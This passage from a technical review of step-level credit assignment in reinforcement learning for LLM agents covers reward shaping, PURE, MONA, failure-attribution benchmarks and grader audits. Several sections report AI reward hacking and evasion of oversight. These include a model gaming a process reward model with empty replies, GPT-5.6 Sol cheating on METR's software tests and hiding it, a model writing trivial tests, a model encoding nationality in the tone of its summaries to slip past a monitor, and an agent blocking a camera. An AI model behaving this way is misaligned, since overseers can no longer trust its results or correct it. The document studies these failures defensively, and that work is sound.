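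Write sₜ for the score of turn t, R for the outcome reward and α for the weight on the scores. Training can use the scores in three ways:

- As rewards, they add to the total that the agent learns to maximise, R + α × (sum of all sₜ).
- As advantages, they adjust the push on one turn: A(turn) = A(attempt) + α × A(step).
- As weights, they scale the attempt's advantage: A(turn) = w × A(attempt), with w normally positive.

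The choice matters for turn 2 of the bug repair, the wrong path. Suppose the scores are the true changes in success probability and α is 1. Using them as rewards brings the total from turn 2 onwards to 1.60, with 1 from the outcome and 0.60 from the changes. The expected total is 0.40, so the wrong path gets 1.20 of credit, compared with 0.60 under the outcome reward alone. The step scores double the credit for a harmful turn because the total includes the recovery that followed.

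Methods that use the scores as advantages usually normalise them first. The six changes have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.155, so turn 2's −0.10 becomes −1.29. Adding GRPO's +1.22 for the attempt leaves turn 2 just below zero. With α at 0.2, turn 2 would still get nearly +1. If the scores are used as weights instead, they can't make turn 2 negative, and a weight of 0.5 leaves it at +0.61.

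Liu and colleagues tested two ways of using iStar's step scores, in single training runs. One added the scores to the outcome reward, and the other turned them into a separate step advantage and added that to the outcome advantage. Separate advantages did better, with success rates of 89.1 against 81.3 per cent on WebShop and 93.0 against 88.3 per cent on Sokoban. Liu and colleagues conclude that credit for intermediate actions should be conditional on final success. But adding the two advantages doesn't ensure this, because a turn with a step advantage of +1.29 in a failed attempt with an outcome advantage of −0.82 still gets +0.47.

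Values of α are hard to compare between papers because the scores have different scales. iStar uses 1 and GiGPO weights its two advantages equally, while TRACE and TRIAGE use 0.2. Normalisation removes the difference in scale but also hides how much the scores differ. If one turn scores 0.50 and another 0.51, normalisation turns them into −1 and +1, which is as strong a signal as a real success or failure.

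Liu and colleagues kept α fixed at 1. Annealing, which lowers α over time, would suit scores that are useful mainly while successes are rare. If α fell steadily from 1 to 0 over 200 updates, turn 2 would get about +0.58 at update 100. By the end, the agent could gain nothing from exploiting the scores, but it would also lose the finer credit they provide. RUDDER's rule, which gave the new rewards more weight when the predictor was more accurate, seems better founded than a fixed schedule.

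### Potential-based shaping

One kind of step reward can't change which behaviour is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for rewards that pay the change in a function of the state. They called the function a potential, written Φ, and the new reward for a step is:

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here r is the original reward and γ is the discount. Any policy that is best under r′ is also best under r. This is easiest to see without discounting, when the potentials in the middle of an attempt cancel and the total reward changes by Φ(end) − Φ(start). The agent can't influence Φ(start), so if Φ(end) is zero for every attempt, all totals shift by the same amount and their order stays the same.

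For the bug repair, let Φ be the success probability, set to zero once the attempt is over. Turn 6 then gets a reward of 0, which is the outcome reward of 1 minus the 1.00 that Φ had reached. The other turns get the changes in the original table, so that table is an example of potential-based shaping. The rewards total 0.60 for every success and −0.40 for every failure.

The argument holds only under certain conditions:

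- Φ has to take the same value at the end of every attempt, including attempts that hit the turn limit.
- Φ has to be a fixed function of the state.
- The discount in the formula has to match the one used in training.
- Training has to count every change in full, including the negative ones. Multiplying all of them by the same α is harmless, because αΦ is also a potential.

The condition that Φ must be zero at the end is easy to break. Suppose the predicted chance of success rises from 0.40 to 0.95 over an attempt, but the attempt fails the grader's hidden tests. If training adds the changes in prediction to the outcome reward, this attempt earns 0.95 − 0.40 = +0.55. An obvious failure, with a final prediction of 0.05, earns −0.35. The agent gains 0.90 by making a failure look like a success. Setting Φ to zero at the end removes that gain.

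For a language-model agent, the state is the whole transcript, so almost any quantity can be written as a function of the state. For example, a bonus of 0.05 each time the agent runs the tests is the change in a potential equal to 0.05 times the number of test runs so far. This bonus preserves the best policy only if the total is subtracted from the agent's reward at the end.

The guarantee covers only the best policy and doesn't extend to the credit each turn gets. If training credits a turn with the sum of all rewards from that turn onwards, the potential acts only as a baseline, so turn 2 gets +0.60, as it did with RUDDER's rewards. Turn 2 gets −0.10 only if training mainly uses the immediate reward, and that requires an accurate Φ.

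Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, used shaping to design a process reward model for mathematics called CRM. For each step, the model estimates h, the probability that this step makes the correct answer unreachable, given that earlier steps did not. The reward is:

r = log(1 − h)

Adding these rewards gives the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. If three steps have h values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, that probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405.

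Zhang and colleagues derive this from the shaping formula, but they also train without any verified answers, which leaves no original reward for the theorem to preserve. The per-step rewards then add up to the model's own score for the solution, and an agent can still gain by getting a bad solution scored highly. CRM's estimate also can never rise, because each step multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. CRM therefore cannot reward turn 3 of the bug repair, which raised the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.55.

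### Cutting negative changes to zero

Dropping negative step scores breaks the cancellation that shaping relies on, though developers may want to do it to avoid punishing useful actions when an estimate is wrong.

Suppose the agent has opened the right file and has a 0.55 chance of success. It makes a bad edit, which lowers the chance to 0.30, and then undoes the edit. If each step's reward is the change in the chance of success, the two rewards are −0.25 and +0.25, which add up to 0. If negative rewards are set to zero, the agent gets +0.25 for ending up where it started, and repeating this four times gives it as much reward as solving the task.

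Sokoban's built-in rewards prevent an agent from gaining points by repeatedly pushing a box on and off a target. The game gives 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, takes 1 point away for pushing it off, and subtracts 0.1 for every step. Without the penalty for pushing a box off, a six-move round trip would earn 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points, and the agent could repeat it until time ran out.

A better way to protect useful actions is to reward only new highs in the chance of success. The loop then gets no reward, because 0.55 is not a new high. In the bug repair, turn 2 would get 0 and turn 3 would get 0.15, the amount by which 0.55 exceeds the earlier best of 0.40. TRCA similarly gives a bonus for rubric items that no earlier step satisfied. The drawback is that an agent keeps the reward for a high point even if it later ruins its work.

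### Paying for the level of value every turn

Some scorers output the probability of success. The variance penalty, at its strongest, also pushes scorers toward this output when each step's input is the whole history. Using that probability as the reward at every turn rewards the agent for taking more turns.

The levels after the six turns of the bug repair add up to 4.15, or 5.15 with the outcome reward. An agent whose chance of success stays at 0.40 through 20 useless turns collects 8.0 and then fails. Once the tests have passed, each extra report adds another 1.00.

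Averaging the level over turns still lets the agent raise its reward by adding reports. The average in the bug repair is 0.69, and ten more reports after the fix would raise it to 0.88. A per-turn penalty helps only if it is larger than the level the agent can maintain. Rewarding the change in level works because an extra report that leaves the level unchanged gets no reward.

Zhang and colleagues measured something close to this in mathematics when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the scores of an ordinary process reward model, with no verified answers. The reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the responses became long and repetitive. In one example, the model worked through an arithmetic sequence problem and then wrote the same heading over and over. A measure of repeated phrases came close to its maximum. A model trained on step rankings instead of step labels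 failed in the same way.

CRM's rewards are never positive, so extra steps can't add to the total. Training with it was stable and reached 77.8 per cent on MATH500, compared with 71.6 for the ordinary process reward model and 76.2 for verified answers. On AIME24 it reached 43.3 per cent, compared with 30.0 for verified answers, but AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the difference is four problems.

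Positive step rewards can lead to very short responses as well as padded ones. Zhang and colleagues replaced log(1 − h) with 1 − h, which is positive for almost every step. Responses became very short, although one would expect this reward to lengthen them, and accuracy on MATH500 fell to 71.4 per cent.

### Summed scores and PURE's minimum rule

Adding up step scores also lets many easy steps outweigh one fatal error. An attempt with 20 sound turns at +0.1 each and one fatal error at −1 scores +1.0. A clean five-turn attempt at the same +0.1 per turn scores only +0.5, so an agent that maximises the sum should prefer the failed attempt.

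Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this is the main reason why process reward models fail in reinforcement learning. When researchers use such models to choose among finished answers, they usually judge an answer by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues apply the same rule in training with a method called PURE. The return for a step is:

- the lowest score in the solution, for the worst step and every step before it
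- 0 for every step after the worst one

Earlier steps share the blame because they led to the worst step. In practice, PURE gets this result by reweighting the scores and then adding them up as usual:

new score = score × exp(−score/T) / Σ exp(−score/T)

The sum runs over all steps of the solution. The experiments use T = 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 become practically 0, 0 and −0.5. The failed attempt above would get about −1 and the clean one +0.1, so the minimum rule ranks them correctly.

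Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on human step labels and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed the step scores, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average on five benchmarks was around 30, down from 39.5 before training. The process reward model had given its highest scores to passages of preliminary thinking, so the agent learned to think about problems without solving them.

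With the minimum rule, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. It reached the same accuracy on MATH500 as training on verified answers in about 30 per cent of the steps. The best version used step scores for all problems and verified answers for a tenth of them. It averaged 53.3, compared with 48.3 for verified answers alone.

That five-point lead is uncertain because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where the combined version solved 33 and verified answers alone solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, they averaged about 46 and 45, respectively. The published average for step scores alone is 49.3, but the five underlying scores average 48.3. Step scores therefore did only as well as verified answers on this model. The evidence that summing causes early collapse is much stronger.

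The minimum rule delays exploitation but doesn't prevent it. In the run without verified answers, the step reward rose sharply at step 270 while accuracy fell. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on the process reward model alone. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when no solution follows.

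The minimum rule may even encourage such replies. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest response is a short one with nothing to criticise. Summing positive scores instead favours padding. With a different baseline, the model wrote its whole solution as one very long step, which also gave the scorer fewer chances to find an error.

Verified answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to stop the empty replies, but the balance between verified answers and step rewards still mattered. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards on another model, the answer checker began at step 361 to accept long, repetitive responses that happened to contain the right answer, and training collapsed at step 365. Giving those responses zero reward helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the filter missed.

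Another weakness of PURE is that it doesn't account for agents recovering from mistakes. Suppose a judge gives turn 2 of the bug repair −0.2 and every other turn a positive score. Before a baseline is subtracted, turns 1 and 2 both get −0.2, and the turns that found the right file and fixed the bug get 0 because they come after the worst turn. Judging a solution by its worst step makes sense in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof, but much less sense for a coding agent whose tests eventually passed.

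### When the success was improper

All the fixes above assume that the outcome reward is right. For coding agents it sometimes isn't, because an agent can pass the tests without doing the work.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent program. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited flaws in the test setup, obtained solutions it was not supposed to see and tried to hide what it had done.

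METR was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the model completes half the time. R&D World reports how much the answer depended on the treatment of cheating:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
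| Successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They come from an evaluation, not a training run, but an outcome reward requires the same choice for every transcript. A grader that only checks whether the tests pass implements the choice in the last row.

Credit assignment can't repair such a reward, and accurate credit assignment may make the problem worse. In a variant of the bug repair, the agent finds the grader's expected outputs at turn 3 instead of the right file, and at turn 4 it writes code that returns them. Finding the outputs raises its chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.95. GRPO gives every turn +0.60 before dividing by the standard deviation. An accurate per-step method gives +0.65 to turn 3, more than any turn in the honest repair receives. Shaping doesn't help either, because it preserves the best policy for the reward as written,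 and that policy may be to cheat.

The outcome therefore needs correcting before it is divided among the turns. If training gives detected cheating an outcome of 0, a value model will learn that looking up the expected outputs tends to end in failure, and the turn where the lookup happens will get negative credit. This works only if the detector catches enough of these attempts. If it catches a fraction d of them, the value after turn 3 is 0.95 × (1 − d), which is below the value of 0.30 before the turn only if d is above 0.68.

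Leaving detected cheating attempts out of training is gentler, but it doesn't discourage cheating and it wastes data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR would have lost data from some of its most informative tasks by excluding such attempts.

### Separate penalties for conduct

Besides cancelling the outcome reward, a developer can subtract a penalty when the detector catches the agent breaking a rule. With a penalty of 1, the expected reward after turn 3 is 0.95 × (1 − d) − d, which falls below 0.30 once d, the share of attempts the detector catches, exceeds a third. A bigger penalty makes up for weaker detection but makes false alarms more damaging.

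The penalty for a violation has to match what the agent gains from it. Liu and colleagues subtract 0.1 when an agent issues an invalid action, which is enough to discourage useless commands but would do little to deter a violation that raises the chance of success by 0.65.

If the penalty is added as an ordinary reward, every earlier turn shares it, so reading the issue at turn 1 gets some of the blame for cheating at turn 3. Applying it only to the offending turn avoids this. The penalty is also best left out of the normalisation for task scores, because otherwise its strength depends on how the other attempts in the batch went.

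A penalty on one turn misses violations that take several turns to set up. If the agent writes weak tests at turn 2 and passes them at turn 5, each turn may look fine by itself. A penalty that depends on a monitor can also teach the agent to hide the behaviour from the monitor instead of stopping it.

### MONA

Google DeepMind's MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", deals with both problems by not crediting a step for what follows from it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps earns a high reward.

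Under MONA, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of:

r_now + r_approval

Here r_now is the immediate reward, and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps don't count. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer understands well enough to approve in advance.

The approval must not depend on what happened after the action. This rules out most of the step scores in the earlier sections, including Monte Carlo reruns, critics trained on outcomes and judges that read the whole attempt. It also rules out the weighted sums above, because each passes part of the outcome back to every turn. In return, the agent gets fair credit for reasonable decisions, such as opening the more likely file at turn 2 even though the bug was elsewhere.

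In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9, and the code then passes half of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores when rewarding the test-writing step, so trivial tests earn 1.9 and thorough ones 1.4. MONA rewards that step only with the tests' own score, so both kinds earn 0.9 and training favours neither.

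Farquhar and colleagues found this over ten training runs per method. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but it did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Both methods used the same step rewards, so the difference came from whether the reward for the code also counted towards the tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers used a starting prompt with instructions to program badly, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

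In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but for an English applicant with the same figures, it stressed how little money was left. Switching the nationality label greatly reduced its score. With MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and switching the label had little effect.

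The experiment shows that outcome rewards can produce hidden signals between steps, but it doesn't show that the monitor caused them. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model scored higher for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

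The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can score twice if it blocks the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from DeepMind's released results. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the intended task in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and perfect approval, it never blocked the camera and did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time.

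### Approval without results, and its cost

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on a step's results. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval of each loan summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it. The model soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the frozen copy responded to it. Monte Carlo methods score steps in a similar way, so step rewards from reruns can carry the flaws of the outcome reward back to earlier turns.

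Good approval is hard to obtain without using results. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with a learned overseer, which predicts whether an action leads to intended behaviour or to blocking the camera. The best run had no blocking but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may not have learned the task. The absence of blocking is therefore little evidence about whether the agent would cheat once it became competent.

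Even with good approval, MONA limits what an agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Similarly, an outcome reward can reinforce a strange but excellent debugging strategy, while MONA rewards it only if the overseer sees why it is good.

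Developers can trade some of this protection for capability by letting the agent count rewards from the next few steps. In the camera task, a longer horizon helped when the approval was noisy, but too long a horizon brought back the blocking. Step length involves the same tradeoff. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that returns the expected outputs directly, so a step has to be short enough for the overseer to check.

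The experiments with language models had only two steps, so it is unclear how MONA would work over 64 turns. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems and suggest improving monitoring first. They would make an exception where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

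## Testing whether the credit is right

A developer who says that a step grader works may mean any of four things:

- The scores match the labels that people give the steps.
- The scores predict whether an attempt will succeed.
- The scores reflect how much each step changed the outcome.
- Training on the scores produces a better agent.

Each claim needs its own evidence because none implies the next. People may approve of most turns in an attempt that fails, so scores that match their labels needn't predict the failure. A model can predict success from the passing tests at turn 5 of the bug repair, although the fix at turn 4 made them pass. Even exact effects can train an agent badly. For example, adding the true changes in success probability to the outcome reward gave the wrong path at turn 2 a credit of +1.20.

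Training can also improve without accurate credit. In the SPA-RL experiments, agents trained with a bonus for executable actions solved as many ALFWorld tasks as agents trained with the learned step rewards.

### Human step labels

To test agreement with people, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 transcripts. Five models each attempted the same 200 tasks, which covered question answering, web research, tool calls and customer service. Each message from the agent counts as a step and gets one of three labels:

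- +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward
- 0 if it is reasonable but has little or no clear effect, such as opening a valid link that returns an error
- −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool result or repeating a failed action unchanged

After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

Two people labelled each transcript independently and agreed on 89.1 per cent of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.767. These figures imply that chance would produce about 53 per cent agreement, since most steps are correct.

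The annotators could consult labels suggested by three language models, and these may have influenced their own. A separate group relabelled 100 transcripts without the suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1 per cent of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly made the work easier. The five-point drop in agreement means the suggestions may have had some influence, but the annotators clearly didn't just copy them, because their final labels matched each model's on only 66.9 to 72.1 per cent of steps.

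Fan and colleagues then had 20 language models label the same steps. The table gives the percentage of all steps labelled correctly and the percentage of transcripts in which the model found the first error or correctly reported that there was none.

| Judge | All steps | First error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
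| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 72.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4 | 42.1 |

Newer models may do better, but the scores for all steps are less impressive than they look. The benchmark's label counts imply that marking every step as correct would score about 63 per cent, and at least eight of the 20 judges scored lower. Giving every step +1 in a successful run and −1 in a failed one would score about 65 per cent. A judge that scores 68.5 per cent may therefore be poor at assessing individual steps.

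The rule for labelling later steps is one reason per-step accuracy can be high even when a judge misses the first error. Suppose an agent makes an error at turn 3 of a 20-turn attempt and never corrects it, so turns 3 to 20 all get −1. A judge that starts assigning −1 at turn 5 still labels 18 of the 20 turns correctly, but it misses turn 3, which matters most for credit. The first-error score is therefore the better guide.

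First errors were also harder to find in long transcripts. On the longest quarter of each dataset, accuracy on all steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points, and accuracy on the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Even the longest group, failed customer-service attempts, averaged only about 16 agent messages. Judges also labelled too many steps correct and had particular trouble with neutral steps, whose usefulness often becomes clear only later.

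A method that agreed perfectly with these labels still wouldn't assign the right credit, because the labels don't record how much each step mattered. If the error at turn 3 of the failed attempt made success impossible, the later turns did no further damage, yet they all get −1.

### Predicting the outcome

Fan and colleagues found that judges with higher step accuracy also tended to be more accurate about whether the whole attempt had succeeded, with a correlation of 0.81. But some judges with similar outcome accuracy, around 57 per cent, differed considerably in step accuracy.

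A judge that matches human labels more often does not necessarily choose better among attempts. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, Fan and colleagues used judges to select one of eight attempts, first by predicted success and then by step labels. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning picked a correct attempt for 64.2 per cent of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning for 58.5 per cent, although Gemini had matched the human labels on GAIA more often (73.8 per cent against 60.2). The selection percentages correspond to 53 questions, so DeepSeek's lead was only three questions.

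Another weakness of success prediction is that a scorer can do well at it by recognising easy tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time on half of its tasks and 10 per cent of the time on the rest. A scorer that identifies only the type of task, without reading any steps, will rank a random successful attempt above a random failed one 90 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Comparing only attempts at the same task removes this advantage.

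Oh and colleagues used the log-ratio between a trained model and its reference model to score other agents' attempts. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model as the scorer, the log-ratio ranked successful airline-service attempts above failed ones 73 to 75 per cent of the time. This shows that the score works on other agents' attempts, but not that it identifies the turns that made them succeed. The TCRM reward models similarly predicted preferences well halfway through a response but were much weaker at finding the first wrong step.

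### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution tests step scores more directly. Given a failed transcript, a method has to identify the step that caused the failure and, where several agents worked together, the agent responsible. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 such failures. The best accuracies at its release were 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the exact step.

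*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is a coarser measure than step accuracy and that one can rise without the other. If a coding agent took 20 of the 50 steps in a transcript, naming that agent still leaves 20 candidate steps. Only step accuracy is relevant to credit assignment within one agent's transcript.

*AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models generally score below 10 per cent on failure attribution. Its own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on failures labelled by replaying attempts with changes and by inserting faults, outperformed much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18 per cent on the Who&When benchmark. Oh and colleagues assumed that the step with the lowest log-ratio caused the failure, and came close to AgenTracer's accuracy on the hand-crafted part of Who&When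 without training for the task.

Human labels are a weak standard for checking credit. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that they are expensive and often ambiguous, and may require expert knowledge. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps to share responsibility for one failure. This makes sense when a bug needs two correct edits and the agent gets both wrong. Correcting either one alone still leaves the tests failing, so no single step is decisive.

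Newer benchmarks make the labels more reliable by deliberately causing the failures. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the beginning of a successful attempt exactly, then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the attempts that then fail. This produced 12,326 failed transcripts, each with a known faulty step.

If each case rests on a single continuation, the error inserted at the known step may not have caused the failure. If the agent already fails 20 per cent of the time from that point, about one in five harmless insertions would also be followed by failure and pass the filter. Repeating the continuation with and without the inserted error would catch most of these cases.

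Artificial failures can also contain clues that real ones don't. *BLADE* (2026) removes traces of the benchmark's construction that would reveal where the error is. Training and testing on different attempts at the same task creates a similar problem, which *ReCast* avoids by keeping all attempts at a task on the same side of the train-test split.

Other benchmarks use natural failures. *CatchBench* (2026) lists AgentErrorBench, with 200 failures labelled by experts, and CUAErrorBench, with 204 failed desktop tasks. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports accuracy with a tolerance, which counts a nearby step as correct. That may be enough for a developer reading a log, but it is risky for training. In a failed attempt that began like the bug repair, a tolerance of one turn would count a method as correct if it picked turn 3, where the agent opened the right file, instead of turn 2,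 where the mistake occurred.

Some failures have no faulty step because the task itself is broken. *Verifying the Verifiers* uses a judge that can run code to distinguish agent failures from defects in software tasks. The best version of the judge reached a kappa of 0.833 with human annotators, who reached 0.929 with each other. Weaker judges too often classified agent failures as task defects.

Failure attribution covers only part of credit assignment. It doesn't identify useful turns or mistakes the agent recovered from, such as turn 2, and it doesn't measure how much a step mattered.

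### Two actions from the same state

To measure what an action caused, one has to compare it with something else the agent could have done. Zhang proves that a simple experiment can do this:

1. Restore the complete state from just before the action.
2. Let one copy of the agent take the original action and another take an alternative.
3. Continue both copies in the same way, with the same model, turn limit and grader.
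4. Repeat this many times and subtract the average outcomes.

credit = average R after the original action − average R after the alternative

The result is unbiased for that particular comparison, but it depends on the alternative, so the alternative has to be stated. In the bug repair, suppose opening the right file at turn 2 gives a 0.55 chance of success and opening the wrong one gives 0.30. Opening the wrong file then has a credit of −0.25 compared with opening the right one. If the alternative is instead a fresh choice by the agent, which opens the wrong file 60 per cent of the time, the average chance of success under the alternative is 0.40 and the credit is −0.10. Both credits are correct, but the second is the advantage that the policy gradient uses.

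Comparing attempts in existing logs requires stronger assumptions. The logs must contain both actions, and no hidden factor can influence both the choice of action and the outcome. RTMC's matched states can violate the second condition when only one of the matched agents has noticed the bug.

Scores from critics, judges and log-ratios are computed without this experiment. Zhang classes them as predictions or model-based estimates until someone checks them against suitable reruns or comparisons. The scores can still be useful for training, but they don't establish what a step caused.

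### The hidden coin

Zhang also gives an example in which you can't tell from even perfect logs whether an action helped or hurt. A fair coin is flipped before each attempt, but the transcript doesn't record the result. The agent takes action A after heads and action B after tails, perhaps because of a memory that isn't in the log. The text before the action is always the same, and every attempt succeeds.

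The logs show that A always led to success and so did B. They don't show what would have happened if the agent had taken B after heads or A after tails. Here are two possibilities:

| | A after heads (observed) | B after heads (not observed) | A after tails (not observed) | B after tails (observed) | Average effect of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1/2 |
| Second world | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 |

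In the first world, A always works and B works only after tails. Averaged over the coin, their success rates are 1 and 1/2, so the effect of A relative to B is 1 − 1/2 = +1/2. In the second world, B always works and A works only after heads, so the effect is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2.

Both worlds produce the same logs, so collecting more transcripts wouldn't distinguish them. A critic trained on the logs would predict success after either action and give both zero credit. A judge could rely only on its own expectations. Restoring an attempt in which the coin landed heads and making the agent take B would distinguish the two worlds, because the attempt would fail in the first and succeed in the second.

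Real transcripts are rarely this uninformative, but coding agents depend on things the log may omit, such as cached files, running processes and the contents of a memory store. The more these affect both the agent's choice and the result, the less a text-only grader can establish about what caused the result.

### Replaying text is not restoring the state

An experiment with restored states can go wrong if it restores too little. Zhang distinguishes three operations that people may all call replay:

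- feeding the earlier text back into the model
- resuming the model's exact internal state, including the state of its random sampler
- restoring the environment from a checkpoint

Suppose someone restarts the bug repair after turn 4 by giving the agent the transcript and a fresh copy of the repository. The transcript shows the fix being written, but the file doesn't contain it. If the tests fail and the agent gets confused, its measured chance of success may be far below the true 0.90, which would make writing the fix look harmful.

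Restoring the files solves this problem, but a file snapshot may omit a running server or a changed environment variable. A basic check is to repeat the logged tool calls in the restored environment and compare the results with the originals.

Even a good replay may add noise. Zhang cites 2026 work by Matteson showing that feeding text back into a model can disturb estimates of token credit. To measure the noise, one can run the two-action experiment with the same action in both branches. The true difference is then zero, so any measured difference comes from chance or the replay.

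Subtracting variances separates the two sources. With a success probability of 0.55 and 50 reruns per branch, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the differences across many restored points have a standard deviation of 0.15, the replay has added about √(0.15² − 0.10²) = 0.11. Effects the size of turn 2's −0.10 would then be hard to trust at any single point, even with more reruns.

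This check misses errors that affect both branches equally. If a package is missing from both copies, the measured difference may still be zero even though neither copy matches the original environment, so the comparison of tool results is still necessary.

### Showing that better credit improved training

An agent trained with step scores may improve for reasons unrelated to the credit. The extra reward may make updates larger, for example, or the method may use more attempts. A fair test needs several controls:

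| Control | Explanation for a gain that it tests |
|---|---|
| Give every turn an equal share of the same total | The added reward helped, however it was divided |
| Shuffle the scores among the turns of each transcript | Any uneven division would have helped |
| Give the baseline the same attempts and compute | More data or computation helped |
| Repeat training with different random seeds | The difference was chance |

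Shuffling is especially useful because it preserves the total and spread of the scores. In the bug repair, a shuffled version might give +0.35 to the closing report and −0.10 to the fix. If training works just as well with the shuffled scores, any benefit from the original scores did not come from identifying the right turns.

A scorer may still beat shuffled scores by learning, for example, that middle turns tend to matter more than late ones. One can test for this by swapping scores between transcripts with the same outcome, keeping each score at its turn number. Few studies run either test, though the GACA study ran a similar one when it shuffled its surprise scores.

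The compute budget can affect results more than the credit assignment does, as the gains from larger groups on AppWorld suggest. If a method reruns the agent to score its turns, the baseline should get enough extra attempts to match the added generation.

Repeating the training runs is just as important when gains are small. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of three points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 4.2 points. Training each method five times reduces the standard error to 1.9 points, which still leaves a two-point lead uncertain.

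Zhang checked which of these details 42 credit-assignment papers reported:

| Reported in the paper | Papers, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with credit for the whole transcript | 40 |
| Test that isolates the credit-assignment component | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget as the baseline | 19, and 21 in part |
| Extra cost of credit assignment as a direct measurement | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
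| No information about uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly all of the 42 papers had a baseline, but fewer than half matched it fully, and half gave no indication of how much their results might vary. As a result, readers often can't tell how much of a gain came from better credit assignment. A missing detail doesn't mean that a method fails, and the papers aren't a random sample.

In a checklist for future papers, Zhang asks for a matched baseline and total computing time, but only recommends measures of variation, such as results from at least three seeds. The checklist doesn't include training with shuffled scores, which would take little work compared with the rest of the experiment because it needs one more set of training runs and no new scorer.

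### Auditing a step grader on 100 transcripts

A developer can learn a lot about a grader before training on its scores. The sample sizes and cut-offs below are rules of thumb, chosen to reveal large problems with reasonable effort.

1. Collect 50 successful and 50 failed transcripts from the current agent, each from a different task that the grader hasn't seen. Include short, medium and long attempts. Replace any transcript with a broken task or a success obtained by cheating.

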